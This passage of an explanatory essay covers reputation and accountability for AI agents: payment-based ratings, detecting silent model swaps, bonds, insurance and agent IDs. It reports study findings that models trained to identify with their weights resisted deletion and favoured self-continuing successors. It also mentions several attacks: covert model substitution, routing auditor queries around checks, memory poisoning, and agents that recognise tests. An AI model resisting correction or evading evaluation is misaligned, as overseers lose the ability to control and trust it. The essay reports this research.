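Linking ratings to payments makes false ratings more expensive only if the attacker can't get the money back. An attacker who pays its own wallet loses just the transaction fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) presents a rating system that accounts for this. It was tested on records from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The median payment in those records was one cent.

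Anduin starts with the providers a buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and then looks at where else those customers spend money. A fake customer can join this network only by spending real money with a provider the buyer uses. Each $1 it spends there can add at most $1 to the score of the attacker's own provider. Creating more names doesn't help the attacker, because together they can't add more to the score than they have spent.

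The researchers measured how often the top provider in each ranking was the new one that the buyer went on to choose. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers in the test.

| Ranking by | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Spending by customers of the buyer's providers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
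| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

When providers are ranked by number of customers, entering the top 25 costs $310. This ranking looks secure only because the most popular provider is hard to overtake. Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers does, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate.

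The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, but an attacker can choose its victims. Reaching first place for the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The attacker also receives the services it pays for, so its net cost is lower if it can use them.

The proof of an upper limit on false ratings assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore doesn't cover a source that serves real customers well to build a reputation and then exploits it. A payment also shows only that someone bought a service, not that the service was honest. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, because a new provider has no rating until a suitable customer pays it, and a new buyer sees no ratings at all.

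### Trust that spreads from known parties

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit how much honest buyers can lose. The system starts from a few parties, called TrustRoots, that everyone assumes are honest. Each link in the network carries a limited amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along the paths from the buyer to the seller.

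Suppose honest agents have two links, each worth 10, to an attacker's group of names. The attacker can add thousands of names and claim that they trust one another with 1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two links. Honest buyers therefore have at most 20 at risk at any time. A payment ties up trust along its path until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees that trust for later payments, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

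Attackers could abuse this by posing as buyers and giving honest sellers bad reports. AgentValve limits the damage by making attackers pay honest sellers first and by restricting the length of each path. If paths have at most four links, each dollar an attacker pays honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

In tests with up to 10,000 invented names, buyers' exposure stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices. That is at least four times the median x402 payment, so the system makes more sense for larger purchases. Somebody also has to choose the TrustRoots, and a new provider must pay one of them a fee to get its first link.

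Like Anduin, AgentValve is weaker against a patient source with one name than against invented names. Its limit also covers only the money buyers pay. If a buyer pays an agent a cent for a delivery forecast and halts a factory because of it, a false forecast can cost far more than the trust the payment required.

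## One name, many copies and versions

A source can keep its name and record while everything behind the name changes. One name can also cover thousands of copies running at once. Hu and colleagues argue that, partly for these reasons, reputation can't work for language-model agents at all.

### The argument against agent reputation

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to work. People roughly meet them because a person has one body, which persists, suffers and can't easily be duplicated. Hu and colleagues think four features keep AI agents from meeting these conditions. Operators can replace an agent's parts one at a time. Its persona, the character it presents, can change with a few lines of text. Its memory is a separate store that an operator can wipe or edit, while its weights stay the same whatever happens to it. Anyone who has the weights can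 copy the agent with almost no effort.

| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same | Replaceable parts, copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The source and its community remember | Detachable memory, copying |
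| Observability | Others can see or hear about conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing reputation hurts | Detachable memory, copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from a punishment | Detachable memory, copying |

If the conditions fail, receivers can't identify an agent, predict what it will do or believe its record, and punishment can't reform it. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose one name may cover several distinct personality states. They think a score is worse than none, because people will delegate more important work to a highly rated agent. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, and that operators and protocols should constrain and monitor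 them in advance.

They also describe ways to launder a reputation. An operator can discard a bad name or put a different model behind a trusted name. Someone else can clone a trusted agent, alter the clone and offer it under a new name, hoping that people will trust it because it behaves like the original.

### Which steps hold

A record can be useful without meeting all eight conditions. A kitchen thermometer can't be punished or learn from what happens to other thermometers, but if its record shows that it always reads two degrees high, the cook can correct for it. To inform receivers, a record needs a stable source, conduct they can check and someone to keep the results. Sanctions, names that are hard to replace and social learning matter for disciplining the source.

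Even an agent without a body may be deterred by the threat of punishment. Hu and colleagues argue that punishment can't deter an agent with fixed weights, because the agent carries no lasting expectation from one session to the next. But the weights were also fixed in the donation games run by Zhu and colleagues, where some models helped far more often when the prompt made the future matter more. Those models needed only a description of what they stood to lose. An operator could put that description, with the agent's current record, at the start of every task, but an operator who profits from the agent's lies has no reason to do so.

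Companies also have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation depends on people who can lose money, jobs or their freedom. By the same reasoning, an agent's reputation could depend on its operator. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have operators who can bear consequences, but they expect such operators to become harder to find.

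Hu and colleagues cite studies in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up its drift from its trained character about sevenfold. These findings are good reasons not to carry a record over from one setting to another, as Mollenhoff warned about witnesses. But a record can still be useful within one setting, such as delivery forecasts from an agent with fixed instructions. They also cite a proof that, for any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, there is a prompt that triggers it, but the proof doesn't establish how often anyone will send that prompt.

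Three of the four features depend largely on engineering choices. An operator can keep a model and its instructions fixed, preserve the agent's memory and protect it from tampering. Tampering is hard to prevent, though. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries. No design rules out copying, although a developer can keep the weights secret. A clone under a new name also doesn't inherit the original's reputation if receivers credit each name only with its own record.

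The claim that these problems are structural is stronger than some of its support. Hu and colleagues rely on *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, but in that paper Perrier and Bennett (2025) call the extent of the identity problem largely an empirical question and allow that future models may overcome it, for example by having a lasting internal state. Hu and colleagues also say that RepuNet, the system built by Ren and colleagues, worked because its agents had persistent names and stable configurations, which implies that reputation works when somebody supplies those conditions. Similarly, in Gatta and colleagues' model, reputation can keep an agent honest without any legal enforcement if starting again is costly and rebuilding a record is slow.

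### When the record outlives the agent

The argument holds up best when it concerns changes to the system behind a name. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 reports and 99% were right. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right 80% of the time. After 100 more reports, the overall accuracy under the agent's name is still 97.3%. A receiver who looked only at the latest 100 reports would notice the fall, but would know much less about rare errors.

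Providers have a financial reason to switch models while keeping the same name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe providers covertly serving a different model from the one they advertise and bill for. A dishonest provider can also mix answers from both models, or recognise an auditor's questions and send those to the advertised model.

Many changes have more ordinary causes. In 2025, the chatbots Grok and Claude both changed while keeping their names. Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times, and its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

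### Detecting a silent change

Outsiders can detect many of these changes without seeing the weights. A model calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word it might produce next, and some services disclose the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the answer. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages several readings from each period and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

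Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, disclose these probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.) In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the model's answers and looks for prompts where two possible first words are almost exactly tied. On these prompts, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, even when it is set to choose the most likely word. A tiny change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and one of the two words stops appearing.

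| | Tracking probabilities | Tracking tied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in controlled tests | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Length of monitoring | Over four months | 23 days |
| Endpoints with a suspected change | 29 | 8 |

An accuracy of 0.9 means the test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one nine times out of ten. Chance would give 0.5. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only answers scored 0.61. Both new methods could often detect a single step of additional training. The two sets of controlled tests used different models, so the small difference between the scores means little.

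Researchers have no certain way to confirm a change they detect on a real endpoint. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight detections in the shorter study, in which requests for a Mistral model had begun going to an entirely different model. In the longer study, the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details. The tests also can't distinguish a switch to a worse model from a software update that leaves the answers just as good.

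The longer study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 35% chance of changing within six months. Suppose 60% of agents are reliable, and a record has made a buyer 95% sure that a particular agent is. If each change replaced the agent with one picked at random, the buyer's confidence should fall to about 83% after six months without new checks. The old record would have lost some of its value, but the buyer would still be more confident than the 60% base rate alone would justify. Random replacement is a pessimistic assumption, since most updates probably change behaviour little.

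Stability also varied between providers. The researchers found no changes across OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been under 1%, so providers can apparently keep a model fixed if they want to. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which suggests that the companies hosting them were responsible.

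A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all of a provider's answers together, while substitution leaves a few answers that are very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adjusts for the general shift and then counts the unlikely answers that remain. None of these methods covers a whole agent, since an operator could wipe an agent's memory without changing its response to a test prompt such as "x".

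### Attaching the record to the configuration

A registry could attach each record to a configuration instead of a name. Hu and colleagues recommend "configuration binding", which uses cryptography to link an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a similar link between an agent's identity and the model that is actually running, combined with a fingerprint of the model's behaviour and a named party who accepts liability.

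Resetting an agent's reputation after every change would be wasteful. An agent's memory changes with almost every task, so its record would barely grow. Operators would also have a reason to postpone repairs, because fixing a fault would erase the agent's reputation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a reset.

*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, offers a compromise by distinguishing the model family, the deployed version, the software around the model and the operator. A buyer could then treat a new version from a reliable family as promising but unproven, and could see whether an operator tended to make results worse. This helps only if the labels are true, which the detection methods can check.

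### Buying a good name

A name can also be sold. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is their name and customers who can't see when its ownership changes. In this model, the market for names is always active, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad firms have more need to buy a reputation because, unlike good firms, they can't build one themselves.

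The earlier example gives a similar result even when a bad source could earn a reputation. In that example, an honest source could expect 20 in total, and a liar that gained 5 from each lie could expect 25. If receivers ignore new names for ten weeks, buying an established name lets either source skip that wait, which is worth about 8 to the honest source and 10 to the liar. The liar will therefore outbid the honest source.

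Hakenes and Peitz found the opposite when customers can see the sale and soon learn what the new owner is like. In their example of a German doctor's practice, patients know that the old doctor has retired and discover after one treatment whether the new one is any good. A bad doctor would soon lose the most profitable patients, so good doctors bid more for practices with many of them, and in equilibrium patients are right to stay. In the agent example, if receivers discovered every lie, the liar could expect only 6 in total and would pay about 2.4 for the name, well below the honest source's 8.

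Agents' names are already easy to sell, because an owner can transfer the token that represents an agent under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*. The transfer is visible on the blockchain, but someone who checks only the agent's score won't notice it. The sale doesn't have to appear on the blockchain if the owner instead hands over the account that holds the token.

Trade in names can also give a source something to lose at the end of its life. An operator that is closing next week risks almost nothing by lying now. If it could sell its name for ten weeks' earnings, and an exposed lie would make the name worthless, a one-in-five chance of exposure would deter lies worth up to two weeks' earnings. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, as this incentive requires. But Filipovich (2000) studied several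 model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names never improved outcomes and could make them worse.

### Ten copies with one record

Copying can also make a reputation more effective. Suppose an operator runs ten copies of an agent under one name. Each copy earns 1 a week from its own customers, δ is 0.95, and receivers discover one lie in five. If they drop all ten copies after discovering any lie, then a lie by one copy risks ten streams of future earnings instead of one. The limit rises from 3.8 to

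0.2 × 10 × 19 = 38

The operator could instead have all ten copies lie in the same week. Receivers would then have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of discovering at least one lie. The expected loss is about 170, or 17 per lie. An operator that could gain 20 from each lie would lose by having one copy lie but profit by having all ten do it. A receiver should therefore rely on the limit of 17, which is still more than four times the limit if each copy had its own record.

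This assumes that whoever decides whether to lie cares about all ten streams. For a copy that cared only about its own earnings, the figure would again be 3.8. If it also expected the other nine copies to lie that week, the record would probably be ruined anyway, and its lie would add less than three percentage points to the risk.

| Who lies | Whose earnings count | Most valuable lie the threat deters |
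|---|---|---|
| One copy | All ten copies' | 38 |
| All ten copies | All ten copies' | 17 each |
| One copy | Its own | 3.8 |
| A copy that expects the others to lie | Its own | 0.5 |

With 1,000 copies, the limit for a single lie would be 3,800, but the limit for lying everywhere at once would rise only to 19 per lie, the same as for a single source whose lies are always discovered. In effect, having many copies makes up for poor detection.

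The benefit depends on receivers warning one another and on each lie having its own chance of being discovered. If all the copies told the same lie and the same evidence would expose it everywhere, the chance of discovery would stay at one in five and the limit at 3.8. A shared record is also more vulnerable to honest mistakes. If each copy had a one-in-twenty chance each week of making a mistake that looked like a lie, the ten together would have a 40% chance. Receivers who dropped all ten after one such mistake would do so after about two and a half weeks on average, so they would have to judge a shared record by its rate of errors.

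### Groups that share a reputation

Economists call this collective reputation, where each member's conduct affects how outsiders treat the others. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, argues that it depends on outsiders knowing individuals only imperfectly. Outsiders who knew each member's record perfectly would ignore the group's, and if they knew nothing about individuals, no member would have an incentive to protect the group's reputation.

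In Tirole's model, some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the damage to their record. An employer may learn that a person has cheated before, but someone with a clean record may just have escaped detection, so the employer also considers how common cheating is in the group. If most members are honest, employers trust anyone they have heard nothing against, which makes a clean record worth keeping, but if most cheat, a clean record earns too little trust to be worth the effort.

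A brief temptation to cheat can therefore damage trust permanently. Tirole supposes that the gain from cheating rises for a single period, and everyone who could be tempted cheats. Because their records are now bad, they have less reason to be honest later. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but employers can't tell them apart from the others and distrust them for years. The newcomers start to cheat too, and the next ones face the same suspicion. A one-period crackdown doesn't undo this, because people have to stay honest for some time before trust returns.

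Ten copies run by one operator avoid this problem because the operator bears the loss on all of them. The problem may arise when ten companies each run an agent on the same well-known model. Each company would get the whole gain from its own agent's lies, while the other nine would bear most of the damage to the model's reputation. As buyers became more suspicious, each company would also have less reason to keep its own agent honest.

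Tirole describes how a group can protect its reputation by expelling members. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car and can punish only the brand, but the manufacturer knows its workers and can dismiss a careless one. A developer could similarly refuse to serve operators whose agents mislead people. It can't do this once it has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model.

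Successive versions can also share a reputation. Hakenes and Peitz describe earlier work in which a firm puts an established brand on a new product only if the product is good, because a bad one would reduce the brand's future earnings. A developer that gives a new model an old model's name takes the same risk. The name is therefore some evidence about a model with no record, provided the developer could have chosen another name.

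### Questioning the same source a thousand times

Exact copies let receivers question the same configuration thousands of times before relying on it, with no copy knowing about the other conversations. No human source can be tested this way, because a person asked the same question 1,000 times would get tired, remember the earlier answers and work out what the questioner wanted. In their controlled tests, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues collected 10,000 samples per prompt from each model.

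If a copy makes no false reports in 3,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 0.1%. Repetition also makes controlled experiments possible. A buyer could tell half the copies that the operator earns a commission and keep everything else the same. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time without the commission and 8% with it. With about 1,060 runs under each condition, the buyer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reporter with a human source can only guess what that person would have said with nothing to gain.

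These experiments could partly solve the problem of the source that waits for high stakes, because a tester can simulate high stakes as often as it likes. But an agent that recognises the tests will defeat them. The results also apply only to the configuration tested. A buyer who tests the public model hasn't tested a supplier's agent that runs on it with private instructions, and an unannounced update can make even a thorough test out of date.

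### Mistakes that every copy makes

Copies of an agent share its faults as well as its track record. Suppose 1,000 buyers each put the same question to an agent that is wrong about one question in 100. If they used different agents whose errors were independent, about ten buyers would get a wrong answer each time. If they used identical copies that always gave the same answer, all 1,000 would get a wrong answer to about one question in 100. The average number of errors is the same, but 1,000 buyers who all expect the same shipment on the wrong day can cause a shortage that ten could not.

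Many agents with different names could fail together. Hu and colleagues cite the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that most of the agents it covered ran on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models. The bugs at Anthropic could therefore have affected many companies' agents at once. Someone who finds a text that fools one copy can also use it on all the others. A buyer may wrongly feel protected against these shared failures because the agents have separate names and good records.

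### What a model treats as itself

In the ten-copy example, the limit was 38 if whoever decided whether to lie cared about every copy, and 3.8 if they cared about only one. If agents make this decision themselves, the limit depends on what they count as themselves. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish four possible boundaries of the self in *The Artificial Self* (2026), which Hu and colleagues discuss: the running instance, the weights, the persona, and the whole system of model and tools. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues found that changing the boundary altered a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Models' descriptions of themselves also shifted towards what the interviewer expected.

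Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether training could set the boundary. For each of several answers to what "I" refers to, they trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would end, but left out any wishes or value judgments. The researchers then told each model about a copy running elsewhere with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that copy was itself. They also asked whether the model would approve a proposal to shut it down and give its work to the copy, or to an equally capable but unrelated model.

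| What the model learned that it was | Called the copy itself | Accepted replacement by the copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without the added training, the models almost never treated a copy as themselves. If that carries over to how they weigh losses, an agent without that training would be nearer to 3.8 than to 38. But what the models counted as themselves changed easily, and a receiver can't assume that two models draw that boundary in the same place. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model can often identify text it wrote from a sentence or two, and examines how its answer depends on the persona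 it has been given.

Hao and Ho measured choices in hypothetical scenarios, none of which involved a reputation. A model that calls a copy "me" may still give no weight to the reputation that copy earns. The models that did identify with their copies also became harder to punish one at a time, because most accepted being shut down as long as a copy took over.

Teaching a model to care about all its copies could have other drawbacks. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to refuse to let a maintainer delete those weights. Among models whose idea of themselves allowed for copies, approval for making a needless extra copy rose from 15% to between 42% and 53%. When models could configure their successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, compared with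 4% without the training. A developer that used this training to protect a shared reputation might end up with a model that resists correction.

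## Giving the reputation to someone who can lose it

An agent may not care about its record, and training it to care could have side effects. Another way to make the threat of losing a reputation effective is to have the loss fall on a party that outlasts the agent. The table lists the main candidates, including the algorithmic corporation, a proposed kind of company that people would own and AI would run.

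| Arrangement | What is at risk | Who detects a false report | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's or developer's name | Future sales | Customers, journalists, outside testers | Nobody, though competitors gain business |
| Publisher that vouches for the agent | The publisher's standing | Its readers and rivals | Nobody |
| Bond | Money set aside beforehand | A judge that both sides accept | The misled receiver or a common fund |
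| Insurance | The insurer's money and the operator's premiums | Claimants and the insurer | The misled receiver |
| Algorithmic corporation | Its assets, and sometimes its owner's | The injured party, who must convince a court | The injured party |

### The company behind the agent

A company with many customers usually expects to be in business long after any one of its agents is gone. If it runs 1,000 agents that each earn 1 a week, and its weekly discount factor is 0.99, its future earnings are worth 99,000. How much of that it could lose depends on how many customers leave when someone catches one agent lying. The table uses an assumed detection rate of one lie in five.

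| Who leaves after one exposed lie | Most valuable lie the threat deters |
|---|---|
| Every customer | 19,800 |
| One customer in ten | 1,980 |
| One customer in 100 | 198 |
| Only the misled customer | 19.8 |

In the last row, the company's size makes no difference, since a single agent with its own name and the same horizon would have the same limit. A large company's name therefore protects receivers only if other customers hear about the lie and blame the company.

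A company may lose little reputation when one of its AI agents makes a false report. If it has 1,000 agents, they make honest mistakes every day, and one more false report hardly stands out. The company can also blame someone else, as Grok's developer did when it attributed two incidents to rogue employees. And it risks only the income that depends on being believed, so a company that mostly sells coding tools would lose little if an agent gave the wrong voter registration deadline.

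When a bank runs an agent on another company's model, the agent's track record could be attached to either company's name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law should connect an AI's actions to the people most able to control them. That would be the bank if its instructions caused a false report and the developer if a fault in the model's weights did, but customers can rarely tell which it was. They can hold the bank responsible in both cases, and the bank can then seek to recover its losses from the developer and threaten to switch to another one.

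### Vouching for an agent

A publisher could vouch for an agent's reports, as a news outlet does when it withholds a source's name and takes responsibility for what the source said. This helps a receiver who knows the publisher but has never dealt with the agent.

The more a publisher would lose by vouching for a liar, the more a receiver can rely on its word. Suppose it charges 5 to vouch for an agent and would lose 500 if someone exposed the agent as a liar. It can expect to profit only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 1%, so a receiver who knows both figures can infer that the publisher thinks this. If only one lie in five is exposed, the chance that the agent will lie could still be almost 5%. If the publisher would lose only 20, it could expect to profit from vouching for an agent with nearly a 25% chance of exposure.

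A marketplace that lists agents but disclaims responsibility for their reports has little to lose if the agents lie. The Iraqi National Congress was in a similar position with its defectors.

A publisher that endorses an agent should specify which configuration and what kind of report it is vouching for, and when the endorsement ends. Otherwise, receivers may take approval of the agent's delivery forecasts as approval of its legal advice.

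The publisher is well placed to discover that an agent has been misleading people, but announcing it would damage the publisher's own reputation. So receivers need someone else to check some of the reports, ideally someone who gains from finding a fault, such as a rival publisher.

### Bonds

A bond is money that a source deposits with a third party and forfeits if the third party finds that it misled a receiver. For a source with no future dealings, honesty pays if the gain from a lie is no greater than the expected forfeit:

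g ≤ pB

Here B is the size of the bond and p is the chance that someone exposes the lie before the source gets its money back. If p is one in five, deterring a lie worth 10 to the source takes a bond of at least 50. If the source would also lose future dealings worth 19 when exposed, a bond of 31 is enough.

Bonds suit agents that exist for only one task, because the risk of losing the money replaces the risk of losing future work. A bond costs an honest source little if nobody seizes it by mistake. At 5% annual interest, tying up 50 costs about 0.05 a week, or 5% of the earnings of a source that makes 1 a week.

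Mistaken forfeits are much more expensive. Suppose the source makes one report a week, and each honest report has a one-in-twenty chance of costing it the bond. The bond then has to be about 67 to deter the same lie, because an honest source can lose it too. An honest source would lose an average of 3.3 a week, more than three times its earnings, so it would refuse to take part. If the chance of a mistaken forfeit were one in 1,000, the source would lose an average of only 0.05 a week.

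A judge can usually establish whether an order arrived on Friday, but not whether the agent that promised Friday was lying. Taking the bond after any false report would punish honest mistakes, which many agents make more often than one time in 1,000. The judge could instead take the bond only when an agent's error rate is well above what it advertised. This protects honest agents, but an agent could tell one very valuable lie and keep its bond.

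A receiver may also overestimate how well a bond protects it. If a source can gain 1 from each of 1,000 receivers by telling them all the same lie, and the chance of exposure is still one in five, the bond has to be 5,000. Each receiver can see the size of the bond but may not know how many others are relying on it. The bond also has to be twice as large if half of all exposures come after the source has its money back.

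A receiver who would get the whole bond might invent a complaint, but without any payment they would have little reason to check. A reasonable compromise is to pay the receiver slightly more than the cost of checking and put the rest in a common fund.

### Insurance

An insurer could promise to compensate receivers for false reports and charge the operator a premium. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions insurance companies among the parties that might take responsibility for some of an agent's actions. An insurer plans for the long term and sees claims from many receivers, so it may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. It can also refuse to cover an operator that won't keep logs or allow tests.

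Insurance can weaken an operator's incentive to be honest. If an exposed lie would cost an uninsured operator 50 in compensation, and one lie in five is exposed, the expected loss deters lies worth up to 10. If an insurer pays 80% of the compensation, the operator risks only 10, and the limit falls to 2. Raising the premium by 0.5 a week after a claim restores some of the deterrent. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the increase costs the operator 9.5 in total and raises the limit to 3.9. An operator that can buy a new policy under another name avoids the increase.

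Insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate fraud. This preserves the operator's incentive to prevent lies, but it may leave the victim of a lie with nothing. Insurance is therefore better suited to honest mistakes, and bonds to lies. Even for mistakes, an insurer that covers many agents running on one model could face claims on all of them at once.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", as a lasting legal entity behind a changing group of AI agents. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

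The owner would give an AI manager a private cryptographic key for acting in the company's name. The manager could then issue tokens that give other agents narrower powers. One agent might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with these agents could check their authority against a public registry. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid token as the company's own act, so the company couldn't escape responsibility by saying the agent had exceeded its instructions.

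A receiver harmed by a false report could sue the company and, if successful, collect from its assets. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. But courts can hold owners personally liable if a company has too little money for the risks it takes or serves as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop these rules aggressively for A-corps.

The proposal is also meant to discipline the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies an agent with stable goals so that a penalty affects the agent that did wrong. They think thin identity isn't enough because people delegate work to agents to avoid supervising every decision. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but not the employee.

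An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the managers of an A-corp to protect its assets and give broad powers only to agents that share their aims. Companies whose managers chose these agents badly would waste their assets and fail. The surviving companies would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and nobody would have to decide how many AIs each one contained. A company could keep one track record even if its models and copies changed.

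This is a prediction about entities that don't exist yet. The closest legal precedents are statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed partly by software. The theory also relies on badly run companies failing, and they may mislead many people before they do.

A-corps, like bonds, don't deter large lies if the assets are too small. With a one-in-five chance of having to pay, a company with assets of 50 has reason to avoid lies worth up to 10, but not one worth 100. Deterring the larger lie would require assets of 500, or a court willing to pursue the owner. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner might pay out a company's assets as dividends and wind it up. Doing this before a lie came to light could leave little for the victim to collect. Lawsuits are also too expensive for small losses, and it is hard to put a price on a missed chance to vote.

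The authors consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to, and that owning property would help it gain that power. They reply that A-corps would acquire resources where legal authorities could see and confiscate them. The AIs would also have more to lose by going rogue, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have reason to stop them. These replies are strongest when a betrayal takes time, but a single false report can achieve its purpose before anyone has a reason to confiscate anything.

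### What an identifier proves

All of these arrangements require someone to trace a report to the party that should be held responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique code and other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents and links to any agents that created it. An aircraft's tail number similarly connects a particular plane to its maintenance history.

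Before relying on an ID, a receiver has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing cryptographic methods can help with all three checks. The receiver also has to trust the issuer, a problem that Chan and colleagues leave for others to solve. Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

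The Agent Name Service is a draft open standard that ties an agent's name to an internet domain. One example name, from Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, is "v1.0.0.payments.example.com", which includes a version number. Another agent can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that whoever is using the name holds the right cryptographic key. A public log records registrations. But anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars a year, so the person behind a valid name may not have much to lose.

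Government work on standards is at an early stage. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including on such basic questions as how an organisation might identify its agents and how they differ from other software. In a later post based on the replies, NIST writes that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades.

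NIST followed this in October with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of a series on identity, authentication and authorization. Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be, and authorization means deciding what it may do. An agent can pass both checks and still give a false delivery date.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity systems now being built for AI agents to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. An identifier can show who is responsible for a report, but not whether the report is true. It can still make lying less attractive by helping receivers trace the lies they discover. Suppose receivers discover 40% of a source's lies but can trace only half of those to the source, so p is 20%. Perfect tracing would double p and raise the limit in the earlier example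 from 3.8 weeks' earnings to 7.6.

Tracing agents can reduce their users' privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes someone whose agent looks for a cheap flight to a job interview. The flight has to suit the person's medical condition, and they don't want their employer to find out about the interview. If several services could link the agent's requests, they could learn all of this about its user. A receiver needs to know that somebody is accountable for the agent, but not necessarily who. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and reveal it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

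### Which changes should reset the record

If an agent's identifier is tied to its configuration, any change starts a new record, even though some changes matter much more than others. In late 2026, internet engineers at a meeting Flanagan attended were still discussing whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

Chan and colleagues suggest rules for several common cases:

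| Change | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| A different underlying model | New system identifier |
| Extra training | New system identifier, linked to the original |
| Reopening a saved session | Keep the same ID |
| Two versions of a conversation that continue separately | Separate IDs, both linked to the original |
| Several instances combined into one system | New ID, which could link to the parts |

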